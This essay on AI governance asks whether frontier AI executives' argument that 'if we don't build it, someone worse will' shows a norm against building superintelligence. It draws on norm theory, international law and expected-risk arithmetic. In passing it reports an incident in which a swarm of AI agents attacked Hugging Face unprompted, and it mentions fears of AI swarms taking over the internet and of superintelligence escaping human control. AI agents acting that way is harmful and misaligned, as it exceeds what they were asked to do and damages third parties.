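# "If we don't build it, someone worse will": is the justification evidence of a norm against building superintelligence?

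## The argument, the possible norms behind it, and the question

The people who run the leading AI companies say publicly that what they are building could do catastrophic harm. One reason they give for continuing is that if they stopped, someone worse would build it instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this reason in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits "or simply places AI in the hands ..." (Amodei, 2026).

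Just before this, Amodei acknowledges the risks of losing control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make these risks more acute. His reason for going on anyway has two parts. The first is the good that AI could do, which would be a reason even if Anthropic had no rivals. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The second part applies only if there are rivals. It is a replacement argument, the claim that refusing to do a harmful thing is pointless or worse because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would do it.

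A speaker who admits the danger needs a further reason to keep building. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an earlier warning of Amodei's and reaches the opposite conclusion, that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless". In Amodei's half-sentence, the further reason is largely the authoritarian rival.

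Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that such companies "control large datacenters, train frontier models" and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users daily. He named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, though he called it "somewhat awkward" to do so. He also named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. The American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei, whom The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quoted at the end of November. This makes the replacement argument initially plausible, because if one company dropped out, others would be near the same point.

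Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Amodei describes what is coming as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, operating at machine speed. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as its word for AI in general, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), and that usage would include even a spam filter. A rule against building superintelligence would still allow a great deal of AI. But "the technology" in Amodei's half-sentence could mean anything from today's chatbots to superintelligence, so a reader can easily mistake an argument against giving up AI for an argument against giving up superintelligence.

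The speakers have different catastrophes in mind. Axios quotes Amodei on casualties "potentially in the millions or more". In September he worried about a repeat of the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that even perfectly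 aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend for it, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

### What would count as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, and breaking it draws disapproval. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the definition that much of their field uses, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Michelle Jurkovich thinks her fellow political scientists have since stretched the word. In *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019), she argues that a norm combines a sense of ought with a defined actor and a specific act expected of that actor. A society has to share all three elements, and they have to be specific enough for people to identify a violator.

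This rules out mere habit. In Jurkovich's example, American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who don't, so drinking it is normal behaviour but not a norm. Frontier AI companies keep training more capable models, and this too is only a habit if nobody would reproach a company for stopping. If investors or ministers did reproach it, for example for handing the lead to China, racing would itself have become a norm.

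A conviction that only one person holds doesn't qualify either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". This is evidence about his conscience, but not yet about any rule that AI developers share. Even a conviction that everybody shares may not qualify. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" is a moral principle in Jurkovich's terms. A whole society may hold it and still have nobody to blame for homelessness, because the principle doesn't specify who must act.

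"AI should stay under human control" has the same gap. Amodei partly closes this gap in his September essay, where he says it is "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them. He names the actors but is vague about exactly what they must do.

Putting a principle into law does not guarantee that it becomes a norm. By January 2017, 165 states had ratified the main covenant that recognizes a right to food. Yet Jurkovich observes that other states do not shame the United Kingdom at UN meetings over the persistent hunger of some four million Britons. Anyone who counts pledges and treaties about AI should expect that some of them also do not reflect a norm.

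The most important distinction for AI companies is between duty and generosity. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Their standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his squad. In Jurkovich's more ordinary example, a woman sponsors a child in Rwanda. Her friend praises her for it but would not have shamed her if she had given nothing.

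In September 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Amodei called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. If a competitor declined to give such access and nobody minded, Anthropic's commitment would be praiseworthy, but there would be no norm. On Jurkovich's account, we can tell whether a norm exists by how others respond when somebody fails to comply.

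Norms also take time to form, and Finnemore and Sikkink divide the process into three stages. During emergence, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. If they win over a critical mass, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm quickly, partly to conform and partly to be well thought of. At internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to spread to twenty states, and some forty-eight more adopted it within the next twenty years. Many norms never get that far. The model describes states, among which a cascade rarely starts before a third have adopted the norm. That figure means little in an industry with a handful of leading firms, where a single holdout could defeat the norm's purpose.

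An emerging norm is one that some actors already press others to follow but that most have not yet accepted. Jurkovich would not call this a norm at all, because many such efforts, perhaps most, never succeed. Her caution is worth keeping even if one uses the phrase, since an emerging norm against building superintelligence would be an attempt in progress that might fail.

### Three norms the argument might betray

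"A norm against building superintelligence" is ambiguous between rules that ask for quite different things:

- The prohibition norm: nobody should build superintelligence.
- The conditional norm: nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show that it will stay under human control.
- The duty-of-care norm: those who build advanced AI must do so carefully and not race recklessly.

A careful company that is trying to build superintelligence follows the duty-of-care norm but breaks the prohibition norm just by trying. Whether it breaks the conditional norm depends on what it can show before it goes further.

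The prohibition norm has advocates, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. VOA reported that she reposted Wang's essay in November 2026 and wrote that Congress must "ban artificial superintelligence". Amodei does not join them. In the first half of his September sentence, which ends with the authoritarian powers, he reverses the prohibition norm, so that the person who declines to build is the one who does harm. He then adds "while building it too fast is reckless", which accepts the duty-of-care norm outright, because "reckless" is a word of blame. He says nothing there about the conditional norm, though he comes near it later in the essay when he writes that AI's growing ability to build its own successors must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

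Altman and Brockman grant more, writing that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control to get it, and that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" the same commitment. They are stating a conditional norm, naming who it applies to, and coming close to saying that those labs ought to follow it. But they don't accept the prohibition norm. In the same essay they find it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the limits they propose on how far superintelligence may exceed people would loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

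The proposal is weakest in specifying the act. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Until someone settles at least where the limit lies, violators will be hard to identify, so the commitment falls short of a norm by Jurkovich's standard.

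The OpenAI commitment is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. A company that would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it would have to hold back even if a less careful rival pressed on. It could not break its promise on the grounds that someone worse would build it, because the promise is about what the company itself will do. Altman and Brockman reduce this tension by asking for shared standards, so that the more cautious companies do not fall behind, but they do not say what OpenAI would do if the others refused.

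### Two readings of the same words

The justification may be evidence of a norm because people seldom excuse what nobody would hold against them. Finnemore and Sikkink accordingly treat justifications as part of the evidence that norms leave. On the confirming reading, executives make the replacement argument because they feel a norm against what they do, and in making it they acknowledge that norm without intending to.

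The normalizing reading treats the same speeches as a cause instead of a symptom, and holds that the justification has made racing seem ordinary, necessary or even a duty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's declared strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company draws the others towards better practices. In his view, Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to run this race to the top, and so induces its competitors to run both races. His complaint is mainly about competitive pressure, which a company can exert without offering any justification.

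*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) bears more directly on the effect of the talk. Bauschard attacks Amodei's case about China as "more asserted than demonstrated", but opens by agreeing that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. One newsletter is thin evidence, and Bauschard may have reached that view without being influenced by executives. Still, if the normalizing reading is right, we would expect to find critics who dispute the details but treat the need to continue as settled.

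Both readings can be right if they are about different norms. Amodei may sincerely feel the duty of care, and strengthen it each time he calls haste reckless, while the rest of his sentence weakens any prohibition on building that was forming. The two effects may reinforce each other, because the more people believe that careful builders must stay ahead, the more a careful builder who quits will seem to be abandoning a duty.

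They can also be right about different audiences. Jurkovich insists that anyone who claims a norm exists should say among whom, and the audiences for these speeches differ widely. Ansari took Wang's warning as grounds for a ban. President Trump, speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in the same month, acknowledged that AI has "some bad elements" but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. In China, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) examined the American executives' September calls for a slowdown and found "an ulterior motive", the wish to keep their hold on the market. A speaker can advance a norm in one of these places and have no effect on it, or set it back, in another.

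The question therefore can't be answered until we specify a norm and a group. The two readings conflict when they concern the same norm and the same people, and the hardest case is the prohibition norm among the frontier companies and the governments that could restrain them. If the confirming reading holds there, the builders have to explain themselves, and a company that gave up on superintelligence would not. If the normalizing reading holds, the company that gave up would have to explain itself instead.

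## When a rule-breaker's justification is evidence of a rule

The confirming reading depends on the inference that people who justify what they do must feel a rule against it. A much-cited legal statement of this inference is in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and for mining Nicaraguan ports. The United States had accepted the Court's authority with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter and had to decide the case on customary international law instead. To establish a rule of this unwritten law, judges look at what states generally do and whether states believe the law requires it.

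States do use force against one another, so the judges had to explain why this didn't disprove the rule against it. They said that practice need only be generally consistent with a rule, provided that other states have mostly treated departures from it as breaches. They added that when a state breaks a recognized rule but defends itself "by appealing to exceptions or justifications contained within the rule itself", the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence is valid. The United States had said that it was acting in collective self-defence, chiefly on behalf of El Salvador. The judges rejected this by twelve votes to three, according to a summary of the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. But the United States had accepted, by pleading self-defence, that using force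 needs a justification of that kind.

The political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie took a similar view in an article of the same year. They pointed out that drunk driving doesn't refute the law against it, even if half the population drives drunk. Much depends on how the community judges the violation and responds. They wanted scholars to study violators' reasons, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and how other states receive them. In 1968, for example, France restricted imports after the unrest of that May and asked its trading partners for sympathy and understanding. It got both, although world trade rules gave it no objective basis for the exemption. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought that scholars who put the episode down to cynicism and a loss of respect for the rules had missed the understanding that France and its partners shared. They conceded that speakers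 can manipulate what they say, and concluded that scholars should handle such statements as carefully as any other evidence.

Finnemore and Sikkink applied the inference to a norm that was still forming. American officials kept explaining why they felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against the mines, Finnemore and Sikkink argue, there would have been "no need to mention, explain, or justify" their use. They distinguish the existence of a norm from a change in behaviour, so the norm could be real even while the mines stayed in the ground.

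In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as a belief about using nuclear weapons, which is distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. When she wrote, no treaty explicitly outlawed their use. But arms control agreements, nuclear-free zones and pledges to non-nuclear states had created more places where a government would have to defend a decision to use them, and this raised the burden of proof for any such decision. Who bears that burden can be a sign of the taboo. If a leader who would use the bomb has to argue for it, and a leader who would refrain doesn't, their society has a norm against using it. This comparison is more informative than the fact that somebody offered a justification. If both the company that builds superintelligence and the company that gives up on building it have to explain themselves, two norms are competing.

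The result of the comparison can differ between groups. In the survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion*, Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and their views depended largely on military usefulness. An American president might therefore face a much heavier burden of proof with allied governments than with voters.

### A recognized rule and a possible one

The International Court of Justice already had plenty of evidence for its rule. Both governments agreed that the UN Charter's ban on force was also customary law. States had endorsed the ban in General Assembly resolutions, and their representatives often called it a fundamental or cardinal principle. Even then, the judges said that declarations were not sufficient and that practice had to confirm them. The American plea of self-defence added little to this evidence. The Court was considering how a breach affects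 an existing rule. The confirming reading relies much more heavily on the same inference, because it uses the justification as the main evidence that a rule exists at all.

The landmine example falls in between. Finnemore and Sikkink published in the autumn of 1998, after more than 120 governments had signed a treaty banning the mines in December 1997. Without that treaty, American statements about Korea would have been harder to interpret. They might have been a response to the far older rule against killing civilians, since mines kill farmers as well as soldiers.

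AI executives' statements are ambiguous in the same way. An executive who says that his product might kill millions, and then explains why he is building it, may be answering to the ordinary rule against endangering other people, which nearly everyone accepts. His explanation is good evidence that he feels bound by that rule, but much weaker evidence of a new rule about superintelligence. A new rule could still develop from the old one if enough people came to think that the old one covers building superintelligence. The new rule would prohibit building it, either entirely or until it was proven controllable.

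The Court also had in mind exceptions that the rule already contained. Self-defence, for example, requires that the state has suffered an armed attack and that its response is necessary and proportionate. Nobody has agreed on an exception for builders of superintelligence who fear a worse rival. The judges also considered claims to new exceptions. If a state relies on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" and other states share its view in principle, they wrote, customary law may begin to change. They found that no one had claimed such a right. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology or its level of armaments, but had not presented them as legal justifications.

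On the Court's reasoning, a defence that relies on an existing exception confirms the rule, while one that relies on a new exception may change it, depending on how others respond. This is close to the disagreement between the confirming and normalizing readings. The replacement argument is a new exception, if it is an exception at all, so we can't tell from the speeches alone which reading is right. We also need to know whether other companies and governments adopt the argument or reject it.

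An exception is also a problem if everyone can claim it. Self-defence leaves the ban on force mostly intact because most states are not under attack most of the time. But if the leading AI companies are only a few months apart, each can always say that someone else would build superintelligence if it stopped. The word "worse" narrows the exception a little, since the companies can't all be more careful than the others. But each can sincerely believe that it is, and if every builder claims the exception all the time, the rule no longer forbids anything.

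### Justification, excuse and denial

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses, though in ordinary speech "excuse" covers both. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses an act admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility. For example, I have a justification if I drop the tea tray to prevent an emotional scene, but an excuse if I drop it because of a wasp.

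The sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman adopted the distinction in *Accounts* (1968), which is about the statements people make when others question their conduct. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong, while someone who offers a justification admits that such acts are generally impermissible but claims that this occasion permits or even requires one. Scott and Lyman were also interested in whether listeners accept or reject these accounts.

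A flat denial usually concedes less than a justification. An executive might deny the fact by saying that his company isn't building superintelligence, which at least suggests that the label is worth avoiding. Or he might deny the standard by saying that building superintelligence needs no defence, which would count against the idea that he feels bound by a norm. The defences that executives avoid can also be evidence. The United States never claimed a right to use force in response to meddling short of an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice took this as a sign of what the United States believed the law to be. Similarly, an executive who felt no rule at all would be free to say that the danger is other people's problem, so it matters whether executives avoid saying this.

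The replacement argument appears in all three forms. "The race leaves us no choice" is an excuse. "It would happen anyway, so we add no harm" is a denial of injury. "It is better that we build it than that they do" is a justification, and Amodei's half-sentence about authoritarian powers is an example of this form. A speaker who believes that building is the better act may answer objectors out of courtesy or prudence, without thinking that building superintelligence is even generally wrong. So the version of the argument that sounds most principled may be the weakest evidence that the speaker accepts a norm against building it.

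But calling a rival "worse" requires a standard for comparing builders, such as how careful they are or what they would do with the result. The speaker is therefore committed to something like the duty-of-care norm, whatever he thinks of the prohibition. If the confirming reading is right about any norm, it is most likely right about the duty of care.

### Excuses that make the breach easier

Gresham Sykes and David Matza, two American sociologists, developed the best-known theory of what excuses do for the person who makes them. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) they argued against the view that delinquent boys belong to a subculture with an upside-down morality of its own. They observed that such boys often feel guilt or shame and often admire honest people. The boys also distinguish between people they may rob and people they may not. If they had simply rejected society's rules,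 they would have had nothing to excuse. Sykes and Matza described five techniques:

- Denial of responsibility. Forces beyond the boy's control, such as bad companions or a bad home, pushed him into it.
- Denial of injury. Nobody really got hurt, or he only borrowed the car.
- Denial of the victim. The person he harmed deserved it.
- Condemnation of the condemners. The police are corrupt and the teachers have favourites, so they are in no position to judge.
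- Appeal to higher loyalties. He did it for his friends, whose claim on him mattered more than the law's.

The replacement argument combines several of these. Saying that no one can leave the race is a denial of responsibility, and saying that someone else would do the same harm is a denial of injury. Invoking the survival of democracy is an appeal to a higher loyalty. An executive who accused his critics of doing China's work for it would be condemning the condemners. The denial of the victim has no obvious counterpart, because hardly anyone argues that humanity deserves to be harmed.

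Sykes and Matza argued that these techniques show that the boy accepts the rule and also make it easier for him to break it. He neutralizes the rule, meaning that he still accepts it but doesn't feel bound by it or guilty in this case. They accepted that an excuse may comfort him afterwards, but they thought it often came first and made the act possible. This is hard to establish by asking people later, because they may have invented the excuse after the act, and psychologists have since tried to test it in the laboratory. The order matters less for AI companies than for a single theft, because the companies train one model after another, and an excuse that someone thinks up after one model is available before the next.

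If Sykes and Matza are right, showing that executives feel guilty does not show that a norm restrains them. The more sincerely they feel it, the more guilt the excuse has to overcome, but it may still succeed. Still, not every neutralization supports the normalizing reading. A boy who excuses a theft still thinks that stealing is wrong, and so do his neighbours. The normalizing reading is a claim about the neighbours, so it needs evidence that other people have adopted the excuse and now expect less of builders than they did before, or than they would otherwise have come to expect.

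### Disputes that settle a rule and disputes that wear it away

Governments do something similar with vague rules. Shannon (2000), in *Norms are What States Make of Them*, argues that states break norms they embrace because of motivated bias. A leader torn between what he wants and what others will tolerate interprets the norm and the situation so that the violation looks acceptable. He can do this more easily when the norm has many conditions and when those conditions are ambiguous. If he can't plausibly claim an exemption, the norm holds him back. Shannon illustrates this with the American invasion of Panama.

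A flat prohibition is the hardest of the three possible AI norms to interpret in one's own favour, though people can still argue about what counts as superintelligence. The conditional norm depends on what counts as showing that a system will stay under human control, and a company that wants to go ahead will be inclined to accept weak proof. The duty of care is vaguer still, because it relies on words like "carefully" and "recklessly". Executives can endorse it without restricting themselves much, since almost any conduct short of open negligence will satisfy some reading of it. It is therefore the easiest of the three norms to detect in what they say, and possibly the least demanding.

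Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, think that the effect of arguing about a norm depends on what people are arguing about. Scholars used to treat all such argument as a sign of decay, while a more recent school saw it as healthy. Contestation over application, meaning dispute about whether a rule covers a given case and what it demands there, is normal and usually makes the rule more precise. Contestation over validity, meaning dispute about whether the rule should exist at all, often weakens the rule over time. In one of their examples, governments argued mainly about how to apply the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities, and the principle came out stronger. In another, the argument over the international ban on whaling moved from how to apply the ban to whether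 there should be one, and the ban weakened.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as most of those it applies to comply and people still call a breach a breach. The United States might even have strengthened the ban on torture by breaking it, if it presented its conduct as a valid exemption or if other states condemned the breach. But constant breaches will eventually destroy a norm, whatever anyone says about them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also expect more dispute over how to apply a norm when it is abstract and requires action than when it is precise and only forbids something. So endless argument about what counts as careful AI development is not a sign that the duty of care is failing, though a similar amount of argument about a plain prohibition would be more worrying for its supporters.

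It isn't obvious whether people who make the replacement argument are disputing a rule's application or its validity. Someone who says "Nobody should build superintelligence, but we face an emergency" is disputing its application, while someone who says "No rule against building superintelligence makes sense while China exists" is disputing its validity. Many speakers will say something in between. Because every leading builder can claim the emergency, a dispute over application can end up having the same effect as one over validity.

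Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, draws the line in another place, between the reasons that people give and the actions they conclude should follow. States can agree on both, on either one alone, or on neither. She gives each outcome a name:

| Agreement on the reason | Agreement on the action | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Norm clarification | After 11 September 2001, most states accepted that self-defence covers state-sponsored terrorism and that it justified intervening in Afghanistan |
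| Yes | No | Norm recognition | Security Council members argued over whether a resolution on Iraq authorized war or weapons inspections |
| No | Yes | Norm neglect | Security Council members let a no-fly zone over Libya go ahead in 2011, for different reasons |
| No | No | Norm impasse | Western states and Russia disagreed over Kosovo's statehood and over the principle that should decide it |

Clarification strengthens a norm most, and an impasse weakens it most. Clarification strengthens a norm even when it results from others rejecting a new interpretation, as they did when the Bush administration tried to reinterpret the ban on torture. Recognition can be fairly stable, as long as nobody's actions blatantly contradict the shared reason. Neglect is unstable, because states that acted together for different reasons are likely to act differently in the next case.

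On this scheme, if two AI companies both slowed down, one because it feared losing control and the other because it was short of chips, an observer would have little reason to expect either to slow down again. Two companies that agreed that superintelligence must stay under human control, but disagreed about whether to keep building, would share more of a norm, although it would not restrain either of them for now. Stimmer counts silence as agreement, which suits international law, where states make the rules by consenting to them. It suits companies less well, since a company that says nothing about a rival's principles may just not care about them.

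Her work also includes a close parallel to the phrase "someone worse". Some states that reinterpret a rule want to change it for everyone, while others want an exception only for themselves and tend to point to their own trustworthiness. The United States openly sought such an exception when it called Kosovo a special case. A builder who says "we may, because we are careful, and they may not" is asking for the same kind of exception. He needs others to believe in the rule, or he would have no ground for objecting to his rivals. But his rivals can ask for the same exception, and if outsiders grant it to all of them, the result is what the normalizing reading predicts.

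### How much a justification should change our minds

How strongly a justification supports the existence of a norm depends on how likely people would be to give it if there were no norm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a hypothesis is true after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

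Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that executives feel a norm against building superintelligence. Suppose also that executives who felt the norm would justify themselves 90% of the time, and that executives who didn't would offer the same justification 10% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of nine. Out of 100 possible worlds, executives feel the norm in 30, and we hear a justification in 27 of those. We also hear one in 7 of the other 70. Executives therefore feel the norm in 27 of the 34 worlds where we hear a justification, so hearing one should raise our estimate that they feel it from 30% to about 79%.

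If unconstrained executives justified themselves 60% of the time, we would hear a justification in 42 of the 70 worlds without the norm. Only 27 of the 69 justifications would then come from executives who feel the norm, so hearing one would raise our belief in the norm from 30% to just 39%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. At 90%, a justification would not be evidence of the norm, because executives would offer one equally often with or without it.

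Finnemore and Sikkink write that there would be no need to justify the Korean mines without a norm, which in effect puts the chance of hearing a justification when no norm exists near zero. That is reasonable for an army, which doesn't usually volunteer explanations for its ordinary weapons. The chance is probably much higher for AI companies, because a company can gain from the replacement argument even if nobody there feels any norm. The argument helps it recruit researchers who worry about AI and would rather work for the careful side. It also helps the company lobby for export controls on a foreign rival, or against rules that would slow its own work. Warning that the product might be too powerful also advertises its power. And executives have to say something when journalists ask about the danger.

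International politics offers some support for a high figure. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022), a Duck of Minerva essay on how norms behave under uncertainty, points out that states can reject a norm without any public justification, yet those that do so almost always explain themselves. It concludes, optimistically, that even rejecting a norm acknowledges that it exists and helps to fix its meaning. But if those who reject a norm explain themselves nearly as often as those who accept it, we can't tell from an explanation whether the speaker accepts the norm, only that someone has raised the matter.

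An executive who feels no norm against building may still offer a justification because his employees, or a senator, would object without one. His justification is poor evidence about his own conscience but much better evidence that somebody is pressing a norm on him, which may still be worth knowing. The likelihood ratio differs between these two hypotheses, and much of the disagreement about the confirming reading may come from people having different hypotheses in mind.

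Ten speeches that make this argument may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because they are not independent. An executive who makes the argument to attract recruits in January will make it for the same purpose in June, and his rivals may copy it because it works. If the ten speeches were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise belief from 30% to 96%.

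The content of the justification can add much more evidence. Suppose that half of the executives who feel the norm also admit, when they justify themselves, that building superintelligence would be wrong if no rival existed, and that only a tenth of the others do. The admission would then have a likelihood ratio of five, and would raise the probability that an executive feels the norm from 39% to 76%. So a useful detail is one that someone with merely strategic reasons would probably leave out.

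### Five tests

The theories above suggest five such details. The first three are mainly about the speaker, while the last two also bear on whether anyone else holds him to a norm.

1. *Does the speaker concede that the act would be wrong without the excuse?* This follows from Austin's distinction and from Scott and Lyman's. For a prohibition norm, the speaker would have to say that in a world without rivals nobody should build superintelligence. If he would build it anyway, for the sake of the cures, the rival is only an extra reason, and he has conceded nothing to the prohibition. If he says only that it would be wrong to hurry, he has conceded the duty of care.

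2. *Does the excuse say when it would lapse?* Self-defence ends when the attack has ended and the response is no longer necessary. A builder who means his excuse in the same way should be able to name a condition, for example a treaty with verification or a lead of so many months, under which he would slow down or stop. An excuse without any such condition works as a standing permission. Shannon's account suggests checking how precise the condition is as well, because the company itself will be judging whether the world has met it.

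3. *Does the speaker also give the excuse in private?* Private letters and internal messages have fewer voters and regulators among their readers, so a purely strategic speaker has less reason to repeat the argument there. If he boasts in private about what he regrets in public, that counts heavily against the confirming reading. Consistency counts in its favour, but with a limit, since Sykes and Matza would expect people to use an excuse on themselves. A private excuse can be entirely sincere and still make the act easier. It also tells us little about what anyone else expects.

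4. *Do audiences demand the excuse, and do they reject it?* If people ask for a justification, they think there is something to answer for. If they then refuse the one they get, they are holding the speaker to the rule, as the judges did in the Nicaragua case. An audience that asks and is readily satisfied is harder to interpret. It may be granting a real exception, as France's trading partners did, or it may be letting the rule go. If the same audience begins to reproach companies for slowing down, the burden of proof has moved to the other side.

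5. *Does the speaker bear costs that fit the excuse?* The International Court of Justice wanted practice to confirm what states declared, and a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to pay for, is the equivalent here. The cost has to match what the speaker said. A company that builds only because its rivals would should be willing to support a binding limit that applies to itself as well, and to give up some revenue when its lead is secure. Export controls that hurt only its competitors cost it little, and an insincere company would support them too. Money spent on safety research is evidence of a duty of care, but it says almost nothing about a prohibition, because a company that fully intended to build superintelligence would spend it as well.

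## Whether the argument is sound

People can sincerely offer a justification that doesn't work. Whether the replacement argument works depends on several premises, which the people who use it rarely state together. For a company deciding whether to build superintelligence, they are:

1. If we stay out, others will build it anyway.
2. They would build it worse than we would.
3. Our taking part does not speed them up much.
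4. We can stay careful while competing with them.
5. Outcomes alone decide what is right.

If all five claims are true, the company ought to build superintelligence, because the world is safer with it in the race than out of it. All but the claim about outcomes are forecasts, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that if we stay out, there is a 90% chance that others build superintelligence, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The risk if we stay out is then 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. If we enter, somebody will certainly build it, and we have an even chance of getting there first. Because we are careful, the risk if we win is only 10%, but our presence makes the others hurry, which raises the risk if they win to 24%. The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 24%, or 17%, so entering makes the world slightly safer. If our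 presence raises their risk to 28% instead, the total is 19%, and entering makes the world less safe even though their risk is almost three times ours.

The break-even point for the rival's risk is 26%. Small changes to the other figures matter just as much. If the others had only an 80% chance of building without us, staying out would leave a risk of 16%, compared with 17% if we entered. If competition pushed our own risk from 10% to 12%, we would gain nothing by entering. Nobody can estimate any of these figures to within a few percentage points, so being safer than the rival is not enough to justify taking part.

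### Would others build it, and would they build it worse?

The leading companies are only months apart, so one of them shutting down would make little difference, and a single employee quitting would make even less. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the position of an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger. As he sees it, OpenAI probably destroys the world even if he leaves, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it.

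But "anyway" might mean next year or in fifteen years. If a company's withdrawal only delayed superintelligence, safety researchers would still have more time, and the 20% might fall. The forecast is also partly self-fulfilling. If each company builds superintelligence because it expects the others to, all their predictions will be correct, even though they might not have built it if they had all expected restraint.

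A company also has options besides competing or staying silent, such as calling for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who believed both outcomes were horrible would at least raise the idea. They guess that the argument about China is an afterthought, because researchers didn't give it when OpenAI began. Their complaint no longer fits Amodei. A September column in The New Indian Express explains that his essay that month proposed four levels of coordination with China, the highest being a full pause. He might argue that governments listen to him only because Anthropic is in the race. That is a fair reason to enter, but only if he uses his influence to slow the race.

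"Worse" can mean less careful or having worse aims. A difference in care matters most if superintelligence is hard to control but not nearly impossible. A careless rival would also succeed if control were easy, and if it is nearly impossible, as Yudkowsky and Soares roughly believe, a careful builder will also fail and it hardly matters who builds. A difference in aims matters most if control is easy, because an authoritarian government could then make its superintelligence do what it wanted. The more likely superintelligence is to escape everyone's control, the weaker the case for getting it before China does, which is a problem for a speaker who warns about both losing control and authoritarian rule. An American company can't easily use the argument about aims against another American company.

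### One vacancy, or one more competitor

The best-known philosophical example of the argument is Bernard Williams's story of George, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) discusses. George is a chemist who badly needs work to support his family. An older colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such objections and would pursue the research with much more zeal.

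The replacement argument fits George's case better than an AI company's. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the zealous man out by taking it. When an AI company enters the race, its rivals usually carry on, with one more competitor. George also helps by doing the job badly, but an AI company that works slowly doesn't keep anyone out, so it has to be both more careful and faster than its rivals.

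The best reply is that talent and money are limited, so a careful company that hires the best researchers and wins the biggest customers takes them away from someone else. It partly takes a place that another company would have filled, but it also makes discoveries that its rivals can use. Scott Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow", staying a year or two behind on models while trying to get ahead in applications. If he is right, the follower's progress depends partly on the leader's, and a company's work helps the rival it fears most.

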